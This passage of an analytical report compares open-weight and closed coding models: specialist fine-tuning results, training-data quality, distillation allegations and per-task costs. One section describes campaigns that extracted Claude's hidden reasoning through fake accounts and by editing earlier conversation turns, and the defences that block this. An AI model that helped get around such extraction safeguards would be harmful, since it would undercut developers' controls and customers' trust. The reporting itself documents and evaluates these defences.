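For each project, the researchers took five versions from the period covered by the benchmark and had GLM-4.5-Air make changes to them. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen 3-32B on 8,000 of the resulting trajectories, made up of 5,000 first attempts and 3,000 second attempts with an overlap of at least one half. None of the trajectories came from the benchmark's bug reports. The reported cost was $1,300 per project, or 16 cents per trajectory. That figure excludes the rest of the 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories generated for each project, though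 anyone repeating the work could generate far fewer.

The table compares the three specialists with their teacher.

| Project (number of tasks) | Specialist, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Specialist, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| SymPy (75) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

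The paper's summary states that the specialised models match or exceed their teacher. With 32,000 tokens, this holds for Django and SymPy, but the leads are about two tasks each. The paper reports low confidence in the claim that the student matches its teacher. With 64,000 tokens, all three specialised models fall behind the teacher.

The way the team chose its training-data filter also inflates the specialists' scores. It tried three settings: no filter, dropping trajectories with long patches, and dropping those with either long patches or long command outputs. The 32,000-token results in the table are for whichever setting scored highest on each project's test tasks. With no filter, the specialists scored 49.9%, 46.7% and 32.3%, all below the teacher. A company with private code would usually have no benchmark for choosing the best filter.

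There is better evidence that training on a project's own code beats training on other code. A student trained on 10,000 general trajectories scored 45.6% on the Django tasks, 6.6 points below the Django specialist and 4.3 points below the unfiltered version of that specialist. Even 16,000 general trajectories weren't enough to match the teacher on Django. The evidence is weak for SymPy, where the specialist beat the general student by only two points and was two points worse without filtering.

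Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any private code. Qwen had probably seen all three projects in its original training, so it may have had less to learn about them than it would about a company's internal software, but its familiarity with Django may also have helped it learn from the new examples. They also predict that a small specialist could outperform the leading closed models on its owner's code. Their experiments don't test this, because the teacher model they used for comparison, GLM-4.5-Air, was only about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025.

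A specialist model can also depend on the harness it was trained in. SERA learned to use SWE-agent's tools and does much worse when another harness presents its tools even slightly differently. In Claude Code, it tried to call a "submit" tool that Claude Code doesn't have. The team had to write a program that translates between the two harnesses.

### More trajectories or better ones?

Nvidia prioritised the quantity of training data. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter open-weight model, as the teacher and trained the student models in two stages.

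In the first stage, the teacher worked on 150,000 real tasks but could not run any of the projects' code. It could search and edit files, but had to judge whether a fix was right by reading the code. The researchers could therefore use the same simple set-up for every task, including those from projects too old or complicated to get running. They generated over a million trajectories, dropped those in which the teacher tried to run code anyway or made other mistakes, and kept 300,000. In the second stage, the students learned from 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code and tests as usual. The researchers kept these whether or not the teacher had solved the task.

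The 32-billion-parameter student, SWE-HERO-32B, scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Nvidia's tests. It scored 57.5% after the first stage alone, and 55.7% when the researchers skipped that stage and used only the 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code. Each of these was evidently as useful for training as many trajectories without code execution.

The first stage helped most with programming languages other than Python. Every training task was in Python, but the full method scored 44.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, against 30.8% without the first stage. Training on thousands of different projects seems to have given the student model behaviours that carry over to other languages.

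Nvidia's smaller student models also scored well, with the 14-billion-parameter version reaching 60.8%, almost as much as the one more than twice its size, and the 7-billion-parameter version reaching 52.7%. These models had 128,000 tokens of context, so their scores aren't directly comparable with SERA's. At SERA's price of about 19 cents per trajectory with rented processors, 313,000 trajectories would cost nearly $60,000. This is only a rough guide to Nvidia's cost, because Nvidia used a larger teacher model and its first-stage trajectories were shorter.

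The CodeArts Model Team (2026) took the opposite approach in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, with a method called STITCH. A simple statistical model first discards trajectories that look unpromising, based on features such as the number of failed tool calls and the tokens used. A language model then divides the remaining trajectories into segments and scores each out of ten, so that good segments of a poor run can be kept. In the loss formula, mₜ is 1 only for tokens that the filter marks as valuable.

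With 752 Python examples, STITCH raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.6% to 43.4% in the team's tests. The paper's figure of a 63% improvement is relative to the starting score. The model scored 34.4% when trained on trajectories without STITCH's filtering.

Much of this gain probably came from learning to use the harness. The CodeArts team used mini-swe-agent, which accepts exactly one command per reply, and reports that training made the model much more likely to write commands that run and to submit its work properly. Shen and colleagues list the same model, without extra training, at 45.0% with 32,000 tokens of context and 51.6% with 256,000. A capable model can learn a new set of rules from a few hundred examples, but Nvidia's older base model had to learn much more than that.

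Stronger models gained little from STITCH on the same benchmark. MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, went from 73.8% to 75.8%, and the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 from 66.8% to 68.4%. GLM-4.7 gained much more in ArkTS, a language Huawei developed for HarmonyOS apps and for which little public code exists. After training on 924 examples, it produced apps that compiled on 61.3% of 168 tasks, up from 42.8%. The share that also looked right on screen, as judged by another AI model, rose from 31.5% to 44.1%.

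The ArkTS result is probably the best evidence here for customising a model. The CodeArts team built the test itself, but the gain is large and has a plausible cause. Before the training, GLM-4.7 repeatedly used TypeScript features that ArkTS, a closely related language, forbids. The training made this error much less frequent. A company with its own programming language or unusual internal tools might see a similar benefit.

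### Choosing training data

Liang and colleagues built a collection from 102,582 past changes to Python projects. They ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,308 (2.2%) that made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing. A student model with 7 billion parameters trained on the resulting trajectories scored 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one with 14 billion scored 30.0%.

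It isn't clear how much the strict selection helped. The researchers trained one student on 400 of their own trajectories and another on 400 from R2E-Gym, with the same teacher for both. The first scored 8.2% and the second 7.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter student, which started from the same base model, scored twice as high as theirs. It had far more trajectories, a different teacher and more context, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause, but it suggests that strict selection cannot make up for having few examples.

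Han compared quantity and quality more directly by scoring trajectories on measures such as how rarely the agent repeated a failed action. Going from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the student's loss by nearly 13%, while picking the best trajectories instead of random ones changed it by less than 1%. Using only trajectories in which the agent had solved its task didn't help either. At 2,000 trajectories, picking the best ones lowered the loss by 3.6%, which Han takes as a sign that quality begins to matter as the collection grows.

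That last result is weaker than it looks, because the 3.6% gap appeared only on test trajectories that ranked highest on the same quality score. On randomly chosen test trajectories, both students had a loss of 0.394. The filter may only have taught the student to imitate the kind of trajectory that the filter selects. Han also measured loss rather than solved tasks, reasoning that 7-billion-parameter models solve almost none of SWE-bench Verified, but Nvidia's student of that size solved more than half.

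Quality seems to matter more in reinforcement learning, where a faulty test directly rewards the wrong behaviour. Zhang and colleagues checked the hidden tests in SWE-Gym by having two AI models flag suspicious tests and then write reasonable alternative fixes to see whether the tests would reject them. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. One task was to add a warning about an outdated feature to pandas, a data-analysis library, but the hidden test only accepted exact wording that wasn't in the bug report. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two with that wording passed. Training on this task would then reward guessing or remembering the wording.

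A common safeguard is to drop every task that the student never solves. In the experiments, this removed many faulty tasks but hardly any of the harm, because the student learns nothing from a task it always fails. The harm comes from tasks that the student sometimes solves for the wrong reason.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 of the original tasks and on 512 checked tasks of similar difficulty, and ran each experiment three times. The table shows the results on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the second version of SWE-bench Pro.

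| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Checked | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The checked tasks gave better results on both benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which differs from the training tasks in its languages and harness. The advantage over the original tasks is only two or three points, and individual runs overlap. But checking the data clearly helped the student more than replacing the tasks it never solved.

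### Newer general models score higher

With no extra training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, in the first row of that table, outscored many of the specialised models, including SERA-32B at both context lengths. Larger general models have moved further ahead, as the next table shows. Each developer or research team ran its own tests, with different harnesses and context lengths, so small differences mean little.

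| Model | Parameters | Published | Extra training for coding | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 32 billion | January 2026 | 25,000 trajectories | 49.5–54.2% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | 32 billion | 2026 | 313,000 trajectories | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, checked tasks | 9 billion | November 2026 | Reinforcement learning on 512 tasks | 62.6% (397 tasks) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | April 2026 | None | 77.2% |

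Alibaba Cloud, which reported the Qwen3.6-27B score, says the model beats Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding benchmark, although the latter has about 15 times as many parameters. Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the larger model scored 52.5%, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*.

"None" in the table means only that users don't have to add training. Alibaba designed Qwen3.6-27B to run coding agents well, so it probably did far more of this training than any of the research teams could afford. The teams' methods may work well, but anyone who downloads the latest model already benefits from them. Specialist models also lose their value quickly. A company that spent $2,000 on a general bug-fixing model in January could have downloaded a better one for free in April.

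Even newer models are available at this size. In November, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) announced that Microsoft's Foundry Local software could run a coding agent on a developer's own machine with Qwen3.8-27B. Later that month, Thinking Machines Lab released the 26-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests.

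A high score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't put these models level with the leading closed ones. The benchmark is public and overused, and fixing bugs in well-known Python projects is a narrow skill. Chai (2026) shows this in *SWE-PreTrain* by training models from scratch only on records of coding agents, without books, websites or other general text. A model with 905 million parameters solved 34 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and one with 22.8 million solved three. (Both counts exclude the parameters that store the vocabulary.) On the less familiar tasks of OpenWSP, Qwen3.8-27B was far behind the leading closed models.

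The published costs also cover only the last step in making a specialist model. SERA's few thousand dollars covered trajectories and fine-tuning, but not the team's salaries or the creation of Qwen 3-32B and GLM-4.6. That is the right figure for a user who can download both models for free, but it is a poor guide to the cost of building a capable coding agent without a good base model and teacher published by others.

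## How far open results depend on closed models

Open results can depend on closed models in three ways. An agent whose code is public may call a closed model every time it runs. A small open-weight model may have been trained on a closed model's trajectories. And American agencies and companies allege that Chinese developers trained their largest open-weight models on text taken from closed models without permission. By 2026, researchers could build and train good small agents without using a closed model. There is detailed evidence that Chinese developers collected a great deal of text from closed models, but much less evidence of how far that text improved their largest models.

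### Open agents that ran on Claude

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, studied the public SWE-bench rankings up to 18 September 2025. They covered 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified and 79 on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, and looked up who had submitted each entry, whether its code was public and which models it used. They found that most entries used closed models, but did not give an exact share. They could not identify the model used in 18 of the Verified entries.

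Eighty-two Verified entries (62%) had public code, but the code was often a harness around a closed model. Only 16 of the 88 distinct approaches in the two rankings had both public code and at least one entry that used open-weight models alone. These included OpenHands, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent.

Anthropic's Claude models dominated the top of the rankings. The best Verified entry, from the software company EPAM, solved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, and every combination of models that scored above 70% included a Claude model. The best entry with only open-weight models used Alibaba's Qwen3 and scored 69.6%. The older Qwen 2.5 was the sole model in 12 Verified entries, compared with 10 for Claude 4 Sonnet, but none of the Qwen 2.5 entries scored above 47%.

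The gap was much wider on Lite, where the best scores were 60.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36.7% with open-weight models alone. But Lite had received no entries since June 2025, so it included none of the open-weight models released that summer. Martinez and Franch also warn that teams may try several models and submit only the best result, in which case the top scores on either ranking would overstate typical performance.

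All of this predates the current models. GLM-5.2 scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's 2026 tests, and Qwen3.6-27B scored about 77% in Alibaba's. A team could now replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an open-weight model and roughly match the top score from September 2025, although some of the improvement may come from memorised fixes. Teams still build open agents on closed models because the newest closed models are better at harder work, as the 26-point gap on FrontierCode 2.0 suggests.

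### Do small agents need a closed teacher?

An entry counted as fully open in that study even if its open-weight model had been trained on Claude's output. In SWE-Next, an example of this type of training, Liang and colleagues used two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, as teachers for older Qwen models. A teacher had up to 40 steps for each task and could submit its work only after changing some code and running at least one test. The researchers kept 3,700 successful trajectories, including some in which a test failed and the teacher then found the fault.

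Liang and colleagues credit their results to better data rather than a stronger teacher model. Their evidence is weak because their tasks gave almost no advantage over a rival collection when both used the same teacher. Their main student models had newer teachers and more trajectories, so this comparison doesn't show how much the newer teachers helped.

SERA used GLM-4.6 as its teacher and SWE-HERO used Qwen3-Coder, both open-weight models. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter SWE-HERO student scored twice as high as the SWE-Next student of the same size, whose teacher was Claude. SWE-HERO's result shows that a small model can reach 60% on SWE-bench Verified without a closed teacher. Nvidia had far more training data, so the comparison isn't evidence that Qwen3-Coder is a better teacher than Claude.

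A teacher model only has to be clearly better than its student, and GLM-4.6 solved more than twice as many tasks as the untrained SERA student. Researchers can also record all of an open-weight teacher's reasoning, while closed developers increasingly show customers only a summary. This matters because SERA's training did not improve the student when the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning. Open-weight teachers also avoid a legal problem, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models.

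The argument does not hold for the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI had no clearly better open-weight teacher for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could improve the model through reinforcement learning or by using a closed model as the teacher.

An open-weight teacher may also have been trained on a closed model's output. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Z.ai collected it for its GLM models. The allegations don't cover the teachers of SERA or SWE-HERO, because they concern Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a month after SERA came out, and Qwen3-Coder dates from 2025. But a researcher who picks a recent Qwen model as a teacher may be using Claude's reasoning indirectly.

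### The distillation allegations

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Federal Bureau of Investigation, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month.

Anthropic, which has published much more detail, says that seven developers based in China ran unauthorised campaigns against Claude, mostly through networks of accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment details. Their main target was the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. The table gives Anthropic's counts for five of the developers. An exchange is one request and Claude's reply. The daily averages are the total exchanges divided by the number of days, counting "May to July" as 92 days.

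| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic accuses the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax, of using the market in resold access to Claude. It says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, probably to collect conversations for training.

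These numbers are large compared with those in the small-model experiments. If a typical coding run takes 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would make about 3 million trajectories, nearly ten times Nvidia's collection. But not every exchange was a coding step. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Z.ai also had Claude write training tasks and judge other models' answers, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments.

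An earlier campaign suggests that developers highly value the newest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, attributes to MiniMax more than 13 million exchanges aimed at agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax changed its approach within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation, first seen in early July 2026, that tried to get OpenAI's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning.

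The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report that November. Their third finding is that much of "the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Anthropic's account of Xiaomi suggests one way this could happen. Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' coding sessions and replayed them to Claude, and many of the sessions had come through services popular with American and European developers.

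Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Chinese officials are right about distillation itself. Anthropic also calls it a legitimate training method, and most of the small coding agents built by American researchers depend on it. But the officials' reply doesn't answer the more serious charges of fake accounts, stolen credentials and the use of customers' conversations without their knowledge.

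### What the evidence leaves open

Anthropic's attributions are fairly credible because they are specific and OpenAI and the American agencies describe the same behaviour. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its records. Evidence that a developer collected Claude's reasoning also does not show how much that reasoning improved the developer's model.

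Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B in April, so the 151 million exchanges from May to July cannot have contributed to that model's score on SWE-bench Verified, although earlier exchanges might have. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by May, before the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, about when the exchanges Anthropic counted for it began. Most of the text in Anthropic's September figures could therefore have helped only later models, such as GLM-5.3 and perhaps Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

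Accepting the committees' finding means assuming that text from closed models accounts for most of the open models' capability, which the numbers of exchanges and fake accounts can't establish. The two sources quoted by Reuters may be closer to the truth, but they are anonymous and may have reasons to play down the role of distillation.

### Customers who asked for Kimi and got Claude

Anthropic says that Moonshot AI silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers using coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. These allegations bear directly on how people test open-weight models.

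Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service at the time could have been measuring Claude for part of the test. Public comparisons often run DeepSeek's models in OpenCode, one of the harnesses that DeepSeek allegedly looked for. Anthropic doesn't claim that the forwarding affected any published score. The safest results come from testers who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Repeating some of the tests on downloaded weights would show whether forwarding affected scores obtained through a developer's service.

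### What a closed model's reasoning is worth

Anthropic distilled its own model in an experiment, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI found the same pattern when it trained students on coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

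The 8.6-point difference shows what the full reasoning adds to a summary of it, but not how much better Claude is than an open-weight teacher whose reasoning anyone can record. Training a student the same way on GLM-5.2's reasoning would measure that.

Both companies have made the reasoning harder to get. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding. Customers with API accounts created after 31 August 2026 also can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, which was a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A two-stage filter blocks requests that look like attempts to extract the reasoning. Reportedly, it wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

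Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. OpenAI measured a narrower effect in internal tests, where attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei reports. These figures come from OpenAI's November account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which also describes work to detect coordinated campaigns.

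Developers blocked from distilling one model may switch to another. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

The measures also disadvantage honest customers. O’Shei objects that people pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Anthropic has given up what 许 describes as meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that technical defences like these reduce the need for the government to act.

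### Would open models stop improving without closed ones?

Open-weight models could probably still improve if they could no longer copy closed ones, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher model to imitate. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, report that Cognition gave Kimi K2.7 more reinforcement learning and got a model that scored 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, while Moonshot AI's own coding version of Kimi K2.7 scored 30.1%. This 12.2-point difference is larger than the 8.6 points gained from seeing Claude's full reasoning, although the tests are different.

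Ornith (2026) describes a more self-contained method for its open-weight Ornith-1.5 models. Each model proposes new tasks, writes a harness for each one, attempts it and learns from the results. In the developer's own tests, the largest version scored 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 56.0% on DeepSWE, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 85.0% and 59.0%.

Neither example is fully independent of closed models. Moonshot AI, which made Cognition's base model, is one of the accused companies. Ornith-1.5's largest and smallest versions are the same sizes as two Qwen 3.5 models, so it may have started from Qwen. Reinforcement learning can also use closed models indirectly, as Z.ai allegedly did when it had Claude write tasks and grade answers. Still, the examples show that a developer with a strong open-weight model can improve it a lot without a stronger model to imitate.

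Kimi K3 ranks first in the Frontend Code Arena, ahead of every closed model. Copying closed models would be unlikely to achieve that on its own, so the ranking is another reason to doubt that copying fully explains open models' results.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up through means such as distillation and talent. They have kept up so far, with a lag of a few months. A developer would stay a few months behind whether it copied each new closed model or did its own research with fewer chips, so the steady lag fits both explanations.

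Cutting off the copying would separate the two explanations, and the new defences come close to doing that. Epoch AI's 8-point gap, with the six-month lag that its stricter rule gives, implies that closed models gain about 1.3 points a month. Open-weight models must gain about the same for the gap to stay steady. If a share s of their gains comes from copying, and copying ends, the gap should grow by 1.3 × s points a month:

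| Share of open-weight gains due to copying | Extra gap after 3 months, points | Extra gap after 12 months, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 100% | 4 | 16 |

The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score alone was more than four points wide, so three months would be too soon to detect an effect even if copying accounted for everything. After a year, the effect should be visible if copying accounted for half, but a tenth would still be too little to distinguish from noise. We can learn little from Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release, because the model came out only about two months after the first of the new restrictions and Moonshot AI could have trained it on reasoning collected earlier.

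A wider gap could also have other causes, such as a shortage of chips in China or faster research at the closed developers. Two comparisons would help rule these out. If distillation matters, the accused companies should slow down more than developers outside the allegations, such as Amazon and Mistral. They should also lose more ground in the skills that distillers targeted, such as agentic coding, than in skills they mostly ignored. One skill they may have ignored is reading photographs of furniture assembly, on which Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind in September. That lag is already longer than the overall average, perhaps because distillation helped with coding, but developers also put more of their own effort into coding.

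The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the closed model's reasoning. Only the accused developers could do that for their own models, but an outside laboratory could run a smaller version with a published base model. If an open-weight model repeated Claude's unusual phrases or mistakes, that would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the developer used Claude's text but not how much the text helped.

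## What each kind of model costs to run

By November 2026, some closed models cost less to run than open-weight models that did equally good work, despite open-weight models' reputation for being cheap. On Artificial Analysis's coding index that month, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 49 at an average cost of $2.94 per task, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50 at $0.90 per task.

Hosts list a price per token. The cost of an attempt is that price multiplied by the number of tokens the attempt uses. The cost per accepted change is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, and on human review time, divided by the number of changes accepted. A model can be cheap by one of these measures and expensive by another.

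### Token prices

Hosts quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, and Claude Fable 5.1 costs the same, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. The October prices below come from the price tracker Amplifying, Kimi K3's prices come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and DeepSeek's come from Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4 vs GLM-5.1* (2026).

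| Model | Type | Input | Output | Price as of (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10 | $50 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10 | $50 | September |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 | $15 | July |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | October |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | October |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | $0.435 | $0.87 | May, before the August rise |

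Kimi K3 costs more per token than the cheaper closed models. Its output price is nearly four times the $4 that Moonshot AI charged for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. The company has since reversed part of the increase. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page, which combines the different rates into one figure, lists $0.70 for K2.6, $2.31 for K3 and $1.54 for K3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's output price from $3.48 in April to $0.87 on 22 May. It then raised prices on 16 August, which Mozilla counts as the first increase in an open model's list price. An increase of 2.3 to 4.6 times would bring V4 Pro's output price to between $2.00 and $4.00, roughly what it was in April.

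List prices also depend on the length of the prompt and how long the customer can wait. GPT-6.1 Sol's input price doubles when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which can happen in a long coding run. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount on the company's newest models for customers who can wait up to two hours for an answer, and 40% for those who can wait eight.

### What one attempt costs

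Because agents resend the conversation at every step, most of their input is text the model has already processed. Hosts keep the results of that processing in a cache and charge much less for reusing them. Suppose a run on Kimi K3 uses 8 million input tokens, 96% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens. At $0.30 per million tokens, the cached input costs $2.30. New input adds $0.96 and output adds $0.75, for a total of about $4. Without the cache, the run would cost nearly $25.

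Artificial Analysis measures the cost of whole runs. Its index averages three tests: its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1, and a set of questions about how a codebase works. Agents attempt each of the 322 tasks three times. According to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each test has equal weight, and the costs combine hosts' token prices with each model's typical rate of cache use. The results below are from November and come from Artificial Analysis' pages *Claude Code vs. Codex*, *Claude Code vs. Kimi Code CLI* and *Kimi Code CLI vs. OpenCode*. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

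| Model | Type | Index | FrontierCode score | Cost per task | Tokens per task, millions | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Closed | 58 | 49 | $7.51 | 5.1 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium) | Closed | 53 | 36 | $2.89 | 1.9 | 15 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Closed | 53 | 42 | $5.12 | 4.7 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (extra high) | Closed | 50 | 40 | $0.90 | 3.3 | 13 |
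| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | Open-weight | 49 | 22 | $2.94 | 8.9 | 42 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (medium) | Closed | 45 | 36 | $0.57 | 2.3 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Open-weight | 40 | 21 | $5.41 | 17.7 | 53 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | Open-weight | 39 | 19 | $0.60 | 17.2 | 72 |

For each of the three open-weight models, there is a setting of GPT-6.2 Sol that scores higher and costs less. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol mainly because it uses nearly three times as many tokens. Its cost per token is only slightly higher, at 33 cents per million compared with 28. GLM-5.3 costs about the same per token as Kimi but uses twice as many tokens, which makes it more expensive than GPT-6.2 Astra.

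DeepSeek may be an exception, since none of these comparisons includes its models. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, against 32 cents for GLM-5.2 and 94 for Kimi K3. Shortly before the August price rise, the programmer Simon Willison described a chart that put a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2.8 cents, with a score of 50. Even if its cost then rose by the full factor of 4.6, it would be about 13 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that scored 51, cost 21 cents in a July comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026).

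OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters in September that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, CloudZero reports. OpenAI stood to benefit from this argument because it had just launched a model with a very high token price, but the measurements support him. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 15% more per coding task, because it used a third of the tokens.

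Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $2.49 per task at low effort and $44.22 at maximum effort, where it scored two points lower than at high effort. The harness also matters. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in OpenCode and 28 in Codex at almost the same cost. Raschka found in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses* that, with local models, Claude Code seemed to use twice as many tokens as Codex.

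These are all pay-per-token costs, but Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* notes that many people use coding agents through a subscription. A developer who stays within a plan's limits pays nothing extra for another run, so the figures are more relevant to companies that buy tokens in bulk.

### CAISI's comparison of two similar models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that were significantly weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token. CAISI compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

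The split result reflects differences between the two price lists. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens, over twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75, but only $0.0145 per million cached input tokens, about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's price. Output cost $3.48 per million tokens with DeepSeek and $4.50 with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that rereads a long conversation many times therefore gains more from DeepSeek's prices than one that reads a lot of new text.

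The comparison provides little evidence about programming in particular, because SWE-bench Verified was the only software test of the seven. CAISI left out PortBench because its method for comparing costs can't yet handle partial scores. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of each model's failures.

CAISI's result was out of date within a month, because in May DeepSeek cut all three of its prices to exactly a quarter of those CAISI had used. With the same token counts, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven tests. The August price rise then removed much of that advantage.

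### What an accepted change costs

Somebody normally has to read an agent's patch before merging it, and a bad patch takes time to read too. Averaged over many tasks:

cost per success = (run cost + review cost) / success rate

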